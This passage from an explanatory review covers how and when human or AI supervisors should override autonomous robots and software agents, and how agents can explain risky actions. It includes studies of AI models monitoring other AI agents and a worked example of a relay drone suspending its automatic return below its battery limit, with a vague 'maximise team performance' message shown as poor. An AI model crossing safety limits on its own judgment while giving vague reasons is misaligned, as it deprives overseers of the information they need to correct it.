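A connectivity of zero means the swarm has split, and higher values mean it is harder to break apart. With the delay, participants found significantly fewer targets, but they sent fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues explain that people waited to see the result of one heading before sending another, which gave the robots time to agree. They take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence.

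The evidence for waiting between commands is stronger for the swarm's cohesion than for the mission. Participants found the most targets when they had no delay and interrupted the swarm most often. Nobody had to wait between commands in the missions without delay, so the experiment cannot show whether waiting alone would have helped participants find more targets. The missions with prediction are more encouraging, because participants sent about a third fewer commands than without a delay and found only one target fewer on average. The difference in targets was not significant, although a small loss could easily go undetected with 21 participants.

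In the missions with a delay, people waited more than 20 seconds after a heading to switch on the spacing rule in less than a third of cases, so they often switched it on before they could see the heading's effect. Frequent users of the rule covered more ground but had larger errors in the swarm's direction, while infrequent users gave the robots more time to settle on a heading. Both groups found similar numbers of targets, so there was no single right moment for that command.

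Steering by hand works only with much shorter delays. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people driving a mobile robot remotely slowed down as the delay grew, but their accuracy still fell. At about 400 milliseconds they stopped slowing down, and their performance continued to get worse. A supervisor can therefore usefully send a heading over a link that is much too slow for steering a robot through a doorway.

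### Whether people can learn the best moment

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested whether people can learn when to send a command. A simulated swarm was moving into one formation when the goal changed to another, and participants chose when to divert it. They learned to approximate the best moment, and did better with displays that showed the quantities on which the robots were converging.

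The displays probably helped because a swarm in the middle of such a change is hard to interpret. Sycara points out that people recognise a group's behaviour from regularities such as a common heading or speed. Robots changing formation show few of these regularities, so a person may not notice when the swarm passes closest to the path it should take next.

Practice did not remove the tendency to act too soon. In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, Li, Nam and colleagues report that people in the 2015 task almost always responded before the best moment. A consistent error like this is easier to correct than a random one, for instance with an on-screen countdown.

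Nagavalli and colleagues proposed in 2014 that software should calculate when to send a command. This requires a model that can predict how long the swarm will take to settle depending on when the command is sent. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests a rougher estimate based on the time since the last intervention, how accurately the swarm holds its direction and how well it stays together.

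But supervisors may not use such an aid. Li and colleagues gave 11 people software that proposed the best sequence of swarm behaviours once the person had chosen how long each should last. Another ten people worked without it. Those with the aid used it for only about a quarter of their sequences on average, and the two groups' results did not differ significantly. Frequent users produced shorter paths, but they chose how often to use the aid, so they may already have been more skilful. The software took up to eight seconds to answer and sometimes left an obstacle between the swarm and its target, which may have made it seem unreliable. Supervisors might be more willing to use a simple signal that shows when to send a command, but this experiment did not test one.

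Designers can also limit the harm from a poor command. Ashcraft and colleagues simulated a swarm, modelled on honeybees, that searched for the best site in an area. An operator who did not know about traps around that site tried to attract robots to it. With a weak command, which affected only robots that were already exploring, the swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its robots. A stronger command also sent robots out from their base, and the swarm lost at least 80 per cent. The weak command worked mainly near the start, because few robots were still exploring later. A supervisor with good information about a late danger would therefore have had little influence.

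### When novices and experts step in

Supervisors of a single robot also have to decide how long to let it struggle before intervening. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied this decision with 27 people at CSIRO and Monash University in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Each person watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint. The robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

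In three of the tunnels, the robot eventually got stuck, for example in a narrow passage or at a dead end. The researchers set the reference time for an intervention at ten seconds after the robot got stuck.

| Group | People | When they stepped in | Area explored afterwards | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 11 | Earliest | Not significantly different from the robot alone | 7.0 |
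| Intermediate | 11 | Later, closer to the failure | Significantly more than the robot alone | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Later, closer to the failure | Significantly more than the robot alone | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to visible signs of trouble, such as a robot that stopped, came close to a wall or returned to a place it had already explored. More experienced participants knew that the robot often freed itself, so they gave it time, and one with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds. One experienced operator still intervened at a junction, but thought afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

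Novices also placed their waypoints less well, so acting too early may not be the only reason they did worse. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates directed the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty, whereas experts guided it away from the places where it failed. Jiang and colleagues did not combine an expert's timing with a novice's waypoints, or the reverse, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

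The timing analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are. Only five people were experienced, and the choice of tunnel accounted for about four times as much of the variation in timing as expertise did.

In the tunnel with the most unusual timing, the robot made steady progress until near the end, when it reached a junction and chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this mistake. Most had used their one intervention when nothing serious was wrong, so the robot explored more on its own than it did when people intervened. A supervisor with unlimited interventions could have tried again, so the limit of one per mission exaggerates the loss from acting early.

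Novices were about as confident as experts, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether the moment is right. However, eight of the 27 confidence ratings were missing. Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. This would relieve them of part of the timing decision, provided the robot could detect when it was in trouble.

### One intervention by an AI supervisor

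Experiments with people rarely show what would have happened if the supervisor had acted differently. With software, researchers can find this out more easily by restoring a simulated world to an earlier state and trying again. *ReplayRCA* uses this method for AI models that watch other AI agents do office work, such as issuing refunds. When a supervisor replaces an action, the researchers run the agent from that point five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The difference in success rates measures the effect of the intervention, accounting for the chance that the agent would have recovered on its own.

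Each of five supervisors saw 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed, without knowing which was which.

| AI supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Change in their success rate | Succeeding runs with an intervention | Change in their success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
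| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0.0 points |

Interventions rescued roughly a third to almost half of the failing runs and, on average, did no measurable harm to the runs that were succeeding. The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, so their difficulty was in finding the action and the moment that would save it.

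OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol shows how timing can matter. When it was given a whole run and told that the run had failed, its single correction raised the success rate by 45 points, about 15 more than when it supervised the same runs live. When supervising live, it intervened earlier than the other supervisors, on average less than a third of the way through a run. In 40 per cent of the failing runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as the one to correct.

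Most of these early interventions made the agent read a document or an order. The agent still had to make the decisive choice later, after the supervisor had used its only intervention. Because the type of correction differed along with the timing, the lost points cannot all be attributed to acting too soon.

The low rate of unneeded overrides is not very reassuring, because 71 per cent of the runs in the test were heading for failure. If only 5 per cent of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, a supervisor that intervened in all of those and in 3 of every 25 sound runs would make 50 justified interventions and 114 unneeded ones. When the supervisor intervened unnecessarily in the simulated office, it usually just issued a refund or sent an email in the agent's place, and the agent then finished the task. Unnecessarily recalling a relay drone from above a canyon would do more harm.

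The test also made timing easier than it is in the field. The software paused at each irreversible action, on average 17 times per run, and waited for the supervisor to decide, which a moving drone cannot do.

### Too early, in mid-manoeuvre or too late

A supervisor may override an action before its purpose is visible, because the danger often appears first. For example, a robot may turn towards a steep ramp, and the reason only becomes clear when it reaches a teammate at the bottom. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a similar problem in software agents. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the very start, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. A single order to go back often made an agent abandon a correct answer and begin an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions.

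This seems to conflict with *ReplayRCA*, where interventions hardly harmed runs that were succeeding. But *ReplayRCA* replaced one action without comment, whereas the early orders to go back signalled to the agent that it was on the wrong track. The paper on failure prediction recommends allowing at least two steps before any intervention. For physical robots, a fixed waiting period is sensible only if nothing irreversible can happen during it.

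An override can also come in the middle of a manoeuvre, when the agents are between their old arrangement and the new one. Sycara's swarm split when it received a new goal too soon, and at Überlingen the controller repeated his order for one aircraft to descend after the other had begun its part of a coordinated manoeuvre. Even a supervisor who is right to want a different plan may do better to wait until the team can switch safely.

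Software agents, too, can do better if they finish before anyone corrects them. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared two ways of using an agent's stated confidence. One made the agent stop and replan whenever its confidence dropped during a task. The other let it finish and restarted the task if its final confidence was low. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three sets of tasks. Low confidence early in a task was a poor predictor of failure. But restarting only works if the team can repeat the task, which it can't do with a crashed drone.

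Even a justified override comes too late once the agent can no longer recover. *RESCUE* (2026) studied alarms for robots controlled by a neural network that takes camera images and instructions as input. The alarms often sounded after the last state from which the robot could still recover. In 14 failures for which the researchers could identify that state, it came at a median of step 44 out of 220, so a supervisor typically had only the first fifth of the available time to intervene.

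The point of no return also depended on what the intervention did. When the researchers used a scripted recovery movement instead of letting the robot's software continue, the last chance to act came a median of 40 steps later, though it came earlier in two of the 13 failures that allowed the comparison. A supervisor with a better command can therefore often watch for longer before deciding.

A supervisor who waits until the agent's purpose is clear is more likely to act too late, and a slow link can leave no good moment to act. Suppose a ground robot is approaching a ramp that it cannot climb back up, and a stop command must reach it by second 60. At second 30, the robot turns towards a stranded teammate, which reveals its purpose. The supervisor needs 12 seconds to judge the situation and send a command. With no link delay, the supervisor can start deciding at any time from second 30 to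 second 48.

With a delay of 10 seconds each way, the turn appears on the screen at second 40. The supervisor sends the command at second 52, and it arrives at second 62, two seconds too late. If the supervisor had a stop command ready and needed only 8 seconds to send it, the command would arrive in time, at second 58.

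## How an agent can explain a risky action by its purpose for the team

Over a slow link, a supervisor may not learn why a robot is turning towards a ramp until it is too late to stop the robot. But the purpose is in the robot's plan before the turn, so the robot can send it in advance, while the supervisor still has time to judge it.

Agrawal and colleagues recommend that an explanation contain the information the agent had, the decision it made and the reason. When an agent takes a risk for its teammates, the supervisor needs to know more than that:

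- which rule or margin the action breaks, and by how much;
- what the team gains from it;
- what happens to the other agents if the supervisor stops it;
- how sure the agent is, and which measurements it relies on;
- until when an override is still safe.

To weigh an unneeded override against a missed one, the supervisor has to know the harm to the other agents and how sure the agent is. The deadline determines whether there is time to ask for more information.

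### Two messages from the relay drone

Suppose it is 14:20 and the relay drone has just dropped below its reserve. A poor message would be:

> Low battery. Automatic return suspended. Continuing mission to maximise team performance.

This reports the danger, but the reason would fit almost any action. A better message, with invented figures, would be:

> My battery is at 9%, below the 10% limit. I am staying until 14:25 to relay for drones 1–3 in the canyon, which would lose their link if I left earlier. I expect to land with 2% charge, based on one sensor that may read 1 point high. To end the search early, you would need to order drones 1–3 out by 14:22.

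Hovering uses one percentage point a minute and the flight home uses two, so a relay that leaves at 14:25 lands with 2 per cent. The other three need three minutes to fly out and will start at 14:22. Until then, the supervisor can bring them out early, which leaves the relay more charge for its own flight. After 14:22 they are already flying out, and recalling the relay would only cut them off. The deadline therefore applies only to the override that brings the three out early, and the agent has to name that override in its message.

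A survey about household robots supports giving the circumstances as well as the goal. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did surprising things. In one case, the robot had to load cups from a table into the dishwasher but went to the dishwasher first, because the door was closed and it could not open the door while holding cups. Participants rated the usefulness of different explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations with the key circumstances averaged 4.38, a long list of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, and the overall goal alone averaged 1.59. The participants were judging written scenarios and did not have to make any decisions, but their ratings suggest that "to maximise team performance" would satisfy few supervisors.

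The relay also has two conflicting goals, to keep the link and to preserve itself. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that current methods of explaining behaviour by its purpose assume that an agent pursues a single goal, or the most likely of several. These methods cannot explain why an agent put one goal ahead of another, which is what the relay's supervisor wants to know.

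### Comparing the action with the one the supervisor expected

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation shows why the agent chose its action over that alternative by comparing the two outcomes.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built such explanations for a ship that steers itself around other vessels. A supervisor either approves each avoidance manoeuvre or takes over. The ship's planner simulates combinations of speed and course. For each combination, it adds up penalties for factors such as collision risk, breaches of the international rules for preventing collisions, and departure from the planned course. It then proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

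The explanation compares this manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, for example the cheapest manoeuvre that turns to port. For each comparison, the software calculates

improvement = cost of the alternative − cost of the chosen manoeuvre

separately for every type of cost. It then reports only the type with the largest improvement, in terms that a navigator uses, such as how close the ship will come to another vessel.

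This keeps the text short, but it leaves out the disadvantages of the chosen manoeuvre. Applied to the relay, the planner's costs might look like this:

| Cost, in invented points | Relay stays | Relay flies home now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the relay | 20 | 3 |
| Lost contact with the other three | 0 | 60 |
| Unfinished search | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 78 |

The software would report that staying keeps three drones in contact. It would omit the extra 17 points of risk to the relay because it reports only costs on which the chosen action does better. For a locally unsafe action, the message should give the largest disadvantage as well as the largest benefit.

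Jose and colleagues showed four experienced deck officers videos of four ship encounters, which the officers could pause and rewind. All four accepted the planner's proposed manoeuvre in the first two encounters, and three accepted it in the last. In the third, with two ships approaching head-on, three of the four declined it. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. The planner could not represent such an agreement, so no comparison among its own manoeuvres could have answered their objection.

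The officers generally found the explanations useful, especially the comparison with an alternative, but were unsure whether they contained enough information for a decision. They also said the explanations added to their workload. One officer ignored them in the simplest encounter because the track on the map was clear enough. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations led to better decisions. The software also gave no deadline for taking over.

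When an agent explains why it rejected an alternative, that alternative has to be the one the supervisor expected. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose actions by reasoning from explicit beliefs and goals, can tailor an explanation to the question asked. A full explanation lists all the goals, beliefs and preferences behind an action, while a contrastive one includes only those that help explain why the agent rejected the alternative. In one example, an agent gets its own staff card to fetch coffee from a kitchen, and the full explanation has six parts. If someone asks why it did not borrow a colleague's card, only two parts remain, that it has its own card and that it prefers to use it. In a test with 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, contrastive explanations stayed about the same length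 even as the full ones grew beyond ten parts.

The filter can also remove what the person wanted to know. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot made pancakes, and the contrastive explanation covered why it used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. People preferred the full explanation here, probably because they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake. Three of the four deck officers wanted to choose the alternative used in the comparison themselves. A supervisor in the canyon mission might ask why the relay does not fly home or why the spare does not take over, and these questions need different answers.

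In a team, a fair comparison also requires a new plan for everyone. If the software changes only the relay's action, the other three carry on in the canyon without a link, and the recall looks disastrous. If it replans the whole mission, the three may be able to fly out first and lose only the last part of the search. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes the general method, which turns the person's question into an added constraint and plans again. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends this method to systems with quantities that change continuously, such as a battery's charge.

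*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes software that explains a robot team's plan by comparing it with an alternative. When a user asks why a certain robot is not doing a certain task, the software assigns the task to that robot and works out a new schedule and new routes. If the new plan is impossible, the software gives the reason, such as missing equipment or the lack of a route. Otherwise it compares the two plans' times for the whole mission, each task and each robot, leaving out differences below about 10 per cent. For the relay, the comparison would also have to cover lost links and battery charge, since a plan can save time and still strand a drone.

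### Correcting the supervisor's picture of the mission

A sound action may look wrong because the supervisor's information is out of date. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as the correction of such differences. They start with two models of the task, the agent's and the person's. Each contains the current situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of every action. The agent's plan is the cheapest in its own model but not in the person's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, and it is complete when

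cost of the agent's plan in the corrected model = cost of the best plan in the corrected model.

The software looks for the smallest complete set of corrections. It starts from the person's model and makes one correction at a time. After each correction, it finds the best plan in the new model and checks whether the agent's plan is equally good.

Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. A person who does not know this expects it to pick up a block, drive off and put the block down. The person's model leaves out that driving requires a tucked arm, that driving requires a crouch, and that tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. The robot only has to tell the person that driving requires a tucked arm, because that alone makes its plan the best one in the person's model.

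Suppose that in the canyon example the supervisor believes the other three drones are still outside and the spare is ready. In fact, the three are inside and the spare has a motor fault. The supervisor also hasn't noticed that the wind has dropped.

| Correction sent to the supervisor | Best plan in the supervisor's corrected picture |
|---|---|
| None | Recall the relay and start with the spare |
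| The three drones are inside | Swap in the spare |
| The spare has a motor fault | Recall the relay before the three go in |
| The three are inside and the spare has a motor fault | Let the relay stay |

The relay's action looks right only after both corrections. The change in the wind makes no difference, so the drone should leave it out of its explanation.

In a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a simulated rescue robot. They first asked people to play the robot and correct a teammate's outdated map. Most sent every difference when they had no limit, but most sent the smallest complete set when asked to give as little information as possible. In a second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. Those who asked for an explanation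 usually judged correctly.

A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects. In this study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections, but their average cost was 16, and people still asked for an explanation of about a third of them. An agent that always does what its supervisor expects can therefore choose much worse plans and still be asked to explain some of them.

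The method requires the software to have the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that it did, and in their experiments they knew which map each person had. A drone team would have to estimate what its supervisor believes, perhaps from what the screen has shown and which alerts the supervisor has acknowledged. Several sets of corrections may also be equally small. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, reports that people value some of these sets more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

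*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) uses a similar idea to decide which parts of a plan to mention. The software estimates which plans the listener considers possible and selects the actions that best distinguish the real one. If the listener thinks four plans are equally likely, mentioning an action that occurs only in the real plan raises the chance of that plan from 25 to 100 per cent, while mentioning one that occurs in all four leaves it at 25 per cent. "Holding position" is a poor message from the relay because a drone with a failed return function would also hold its position. "Leaving at 14:25, when drones 1–3 are out" rules out more of the alternatives.

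### When to interrupt and how much to say

A team that explained every action would overwhelm its supervisor. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by about 3.3, which suggests that agents should explain surprising actions. Their software therefore keeps a list of the actions a user would expect to follow each action. If the robot is about to do something not on the list, it explains the action and then adds it to the list. The explanation gives the circumstances behind the action and the steps that will change them, such as opening the dishwasher door.

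This rule would work badly for the relay drone. The drone keeps hovering, so its sequence of actions contains no surprise, even though it is surprising that it has not flown home. Once the software has explained one low-battery hover, it will treat the next as expected, even if the drone is hovering because its return function failed. A team also needs a trigger that sends a message whenever an agent is about to cross a safety margin, however often it has done so before.

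The agent should send its message before the supervisor has to decide. Jose and colleagues' software simulated the ship and surrounding traffic ahead in five-second steps until the planner first changed the ship's speed or course, so the supervisor could read about the manoeuvre before it began. The relay could likewise predict when it will reach 10 per cent and send its message some minutes earlier, giving the supervisor more than the two minutes in the example.

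Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied how much text a supervisor of several drones can take in. Their first design showed a box with the drone's action, the reason for it and the changes to the drone's flight. In a trial with students, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. The researchers then put a short note beside each drone on the map, pairing the event with the drone's response, such as mist with flying lower and slower. The larger box appeared only when the drone's confidence was low.

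Seventy-eight online workers and seven people with drone experience took part in a test of the new design. Each worker watched one of five videos, while the people with drone experience watched all five. When two drones acted at once, 64 per cent of the workers understood both events from short notes, compared with 48 per cent when the detailed box appeared. With about 16 workers per video, the difference is only two or three people. Still, comments from both groups also suggest that short notes are easier to follow, because the most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

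The good message from the relay is probably too long to fit on the map. The drone could first show "Battery 9%. Relaying for 1–3 until 14:25. Decide by 14:22" and give the rest if the supervisor asks. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* also recommends shorter answers in emergencies. In its design, all the robot's data passes through one component that makes the main decisions and stores the reasons, so a longer answer can draw on that record. The component can also test an instruction without carrying it out. For example, if an inspector asks why a rover cannot go somewhere, it tests the instruction and reports which rule blocks it. Before recalling the relay, a supervisor with similar software could test the command and see which links would fail.

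### What a supervisor can learn before the mission

Some explanations take too long to absorb during a mission but are useful beforehand. For example, a supervisor may want to check that drones following a joint plan won't collide. A single map of all the routes is hard to read because lines can cross even if the drones pass at different times. Almagor and Lahijanian proposed dividing the plan into a few time segments and drawing a separate picture for each, so that no two routes meet in any picture.

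Suppose one drone passes a crossing point at second 10 and another at second 25. If the software divides the plan at second 15, each picture shows only one drone going through that point. A person can check each picture at a glance without working out times.

*Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) adapts a standard route planner to look for collision-free routes that need only a few such pictures. *MAPS-X* (2020) applies the idea to motion planning for several robots. Kottinger and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in the size of the environment as well as the number of agents, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A plan that people can check may also require longer routes. The pictures show that the routes are separate but not why each drone is there. For the canyon, designers could add a line for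 each radio link to show the supervisor that three drones depend on the relay.

Recordings of past behaviour can teach a supervisor where an agent tends to go wrong. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *Trust me on this*, looked for the most instructive set of clips to show before a person supervises an agent. For each candidate set S, they trained a simple program on those clips alone and tested how well it predicted the agent's actions in situations it had not seen:

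score(S) = average of log P(action the agent took | situation).

The program learns a lot about the agent from a high-scoring set of clips, and Menkes and colleagues expected that people would too. There were too many possible sets to test them all, so their software repeatedly combined clips from the best sets found so far.

They tested this with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway but badly in the leftmost lane, where it only accelerated or only slowed down. After watching five clips, 160 people saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Those who had watched a high-scoring set of clips recognised the left-lane problem more often than those who had watched a low-scoring set (p = 0.02). Only five of the ten questions had a correct answer, and nobody had to take over from a moving car. The reported comparison is between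 high-scoring and low-scoring sets, so it does not show how much either helped compared with watching no clips.

The score may select the wrong clips for rare faults. If a relay's battery sensor fails on one flight in 200, clips of that failure hardly improve the average prediction, so the software will probably leave them out. The supervisor would then learn that relays often stay up below their battery reserve and land safely, but not how to recognize a faulty relay. Menkes and colleagues also found in an early trial that collisions in the clips dominated people's impression of an agent. A training set for the canyon team should probably include low-battery hovers by both working and faulty relays, chosen by people who know the faults.

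### When the agent's own model is wrong

An explanation drawn from the agent's model repeats that model's errors. If the relay drone's battery sensor read five points too high, the drone would have 4 per cent left at 14:20 instead of 9. It would send the same message, with the same expected landing charge and deadline, but its battery would be empty at 14:24, a minute before the other three were out of the canyon.

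In model reconciliation, an explanation can only move the supervisor's view toward the agent's, because Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the planner's own model. If the supervisor correctly suspects a weak battery that the agent's model misses, the software will treat the suspicion as a difference to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could dispute an explanation and have the robot's model changed instead, but their method does not do this. Their experiments also did not test whether people would notice a false correction.

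People often accept false explanations. In one of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's videos, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven people with drone experience believed someone was there. In another video, a drone confidently reported mist in clear weather, and only two of the seven noticed the error. The design withheld the detailed box with the images behind the drone's decision because the drone was confident. A supervisor needs those images most when a drone is confident and wrong, so an agent's confidence alone should not decide how much evidence the supervisor can see.

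Explanations can still expose errors if they show the data used to make the plan. In one example from Schneider and colleagues, the software's explanation for giving a job to an ambulance listed the ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second, compared with 4 for a dump truck. The ambulance's true speed was 8 metres per second, and a person who knows ambulances could notice the mistake.

Schneider and colleagues tested this with 22 people, who checked plans for four rescue robots and seven tasks. The researchers had put errors into some of the descriptions of the robots and tasks. People who received these explanations corrected 62.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 29.5 per cent for those who received a table of time differences. However, after finishing, they correctly judged whether any errors remained in only 18 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for the other group. An explanation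 can therefore help a person find some mistakes and still leave them wrongly believing that the plan is now correct.

The relay's message could include a fact that does not come from the battery sensor, such as the takeoff time. If the relay took off fully charged at 12:44 and uses about one percentage point a minute, it should have about 4 per cent left after 96 minutes, not 9. A supervisor who noticed the difference could order the other three out at once. They would be clear by 14:23, with about a minute of relay time to spare, and the relay could land on the rim instead of trying to fly home.

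## Whether explanation and trust lead to better overrides

A supervisor who checks the relay's takeoff time will order the other drones out early only when the battery reading is wrong. Explanations can also make a supervisor more or less willing to override in general, regardless of whether the override is justified. Studies often fail to separate these two effects because they count overrides or measure trust without assessing whether each override was justified.

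Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 locally unsafe actions, of which 80 are right for the mission and 20 are mistakes. An unneeded override has a loss of 25 and a missed one a loss of 100, as in the canyon before the three drones go in. With invented figures, two kinds of explanation might have these effects:

| Explanation | Sound actions overridden, of 80 | Mistakes overridden, of 20 | Total loss |
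|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 16 | 1,000 |
| Reassuring | 12 | 8 | 1,500 |
| Informative | 12 | 18 | 500 |

Both explanations halve the number of unneeded overrides, but one increases the total loss by half and the other cuts it by half. Researchers can detect this difference only in experiments where the agent sometimes acts wrongly.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, studied an agent that sometimes gave wrong advice. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and the agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. They completed three blocks of eight missions, and the agent disclosed a different amount about its plans in each block. In three of the eight missions, the agent's advice was wrong because of outside information,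 such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, so a participant who always accepted the first choice would have been right five times in eight.

The researchers counted both correct rejections and correct acceptances, and performance improved as the agent disclosed more. Trust also rose, but workload and response times did not. This is better evidence for explanations than a fall in overrides would be, because an explanation that merely reassured people would also reduce overrides by leading them to accept wrong plans. The type of mistake probably helped, though, because participants could compare the agent's reasons with what the commander wanted. A supervisor often has nothing to check a faulty battery reading against.

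*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports similar results for two other military interfaces, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for managing a team of different robotic vehicles. As the agents disclosed more, the teams performed better and people's trust matched the agents' reliability more closely. At that stage, DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, counted only five experiments that had varied how much an agent disclosed and measured the effects.

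Knowing how often an agent is wrong is less useful than knowing when. In the experiment described in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), an AI advises people whether to carry out or abort a planned trajectory. It is right 60 per cent of the time and fails in particular weather conditions. Someone who always follows its advice is right in 60 per cent of cases. Someone who learns only the overall rate, and so follows the advice six times in ten at random, is right in

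0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent

of cases, which is worse. Someone who learns which weather causes the failures can be right every time. Similarly, a general warning that relay drones sometimes misjudge their batteries might lead a supervisor to recall more relays without recalling the right ones.

### Firefighting robots at Delft

A group at Delft University of Technology tested explanations in a simulated office fire. A robot searches 14 offices for victims, and some decisions put people at risk, such as whether to send firefighters into the building. The robot predicts how morally sensitive each decision is. It makes the less sensitive ones itself and leaves the rest to a human supervisor, who can override the robot by taking back any decision.

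*Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024) compared two types of explanation with 40 people, 20 for each type. One group saw how much each feature of the situation, such as the temperature, contributed to the robot's prediction. The other group saw general rules, such as that sensitivity is always high enough for a human to decide when several people are involved and the temperature is close to the safety limit. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how often they took decisions back (p = 0.33 for the last).

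Some of the rules were hard to use. When the robot handed over a decision about a victim far from the fire's source in a very hot building, it added that sensitivity exceeds the limit in 30.77 per cent of such cases. A supervisor could take this to mean that the robot should usually have made the decision itself.

Two related Delft projects also found no significant effect. Ibanez tested explanations that adapted to the user, again with 40 people. Negrila, in *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, found that trust and satisfaction were already good with the baseline, and suggests that visual explanations may have overloaded people with information. The comparison group in Pandeva's project also received fairly detailed explanations. Pandeva notes that the robot behaved capably and consistently throughout, which may have earned people's trust regardless of what it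 told them. Because there was so little to correct, even a very informative explanation could hardly have improved overrides. Groups of 20 are also too small to reveal modest effects.

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, came closer to separating the two effects. In this experiment, 72 people each worked with two versions of the robot. To predict sensitivity, the researchers had first asked 54 people to rate various situations. For a decision to send in a firefighter to rescue someone, the formula was

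S = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D,

where R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the fire's source. T and D are otherwise 0. In a very hot building with 40 minutes left and a victim far from the source, S is 4.47. One robot left every decision above 3.5 to the human, so it would hand this one over. The other did so only above 5.0, so it would decide for itself. The people in the survey became uncomfortable with a robot deciding once S passed about 4.2, so by that standard the participant should take this decision back from the second robot.

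A third of the participants received only basic information about each decision, a third also saw what each feature contributed, and a third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options. Those who saw the consequences took back significantly more decisions than either of the other groups. With the more independent robot, they took back decisions more often as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other two groups' rates stayed flat. Seeing the consequences therefore seems to have increased overrides mostly where they were needed.

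The evidence for this pattern is limited because it comes from a graph in which each point represents about 25 decisions on average, and the overall link between explanation and overriding was weak. Across all three groups, people took back only 27 per cent of the decisions at or above 4.2 that the more independent robot had kept. The standard for a needed override also reflects how comfortable people felt, and the robot's own decisions followed firefighting guidelines. The experiment therefore shows better judgement about when a person should decide, but not that the person's decision was better than the robot's. The explanations did not significantly change the share of victims rescued.

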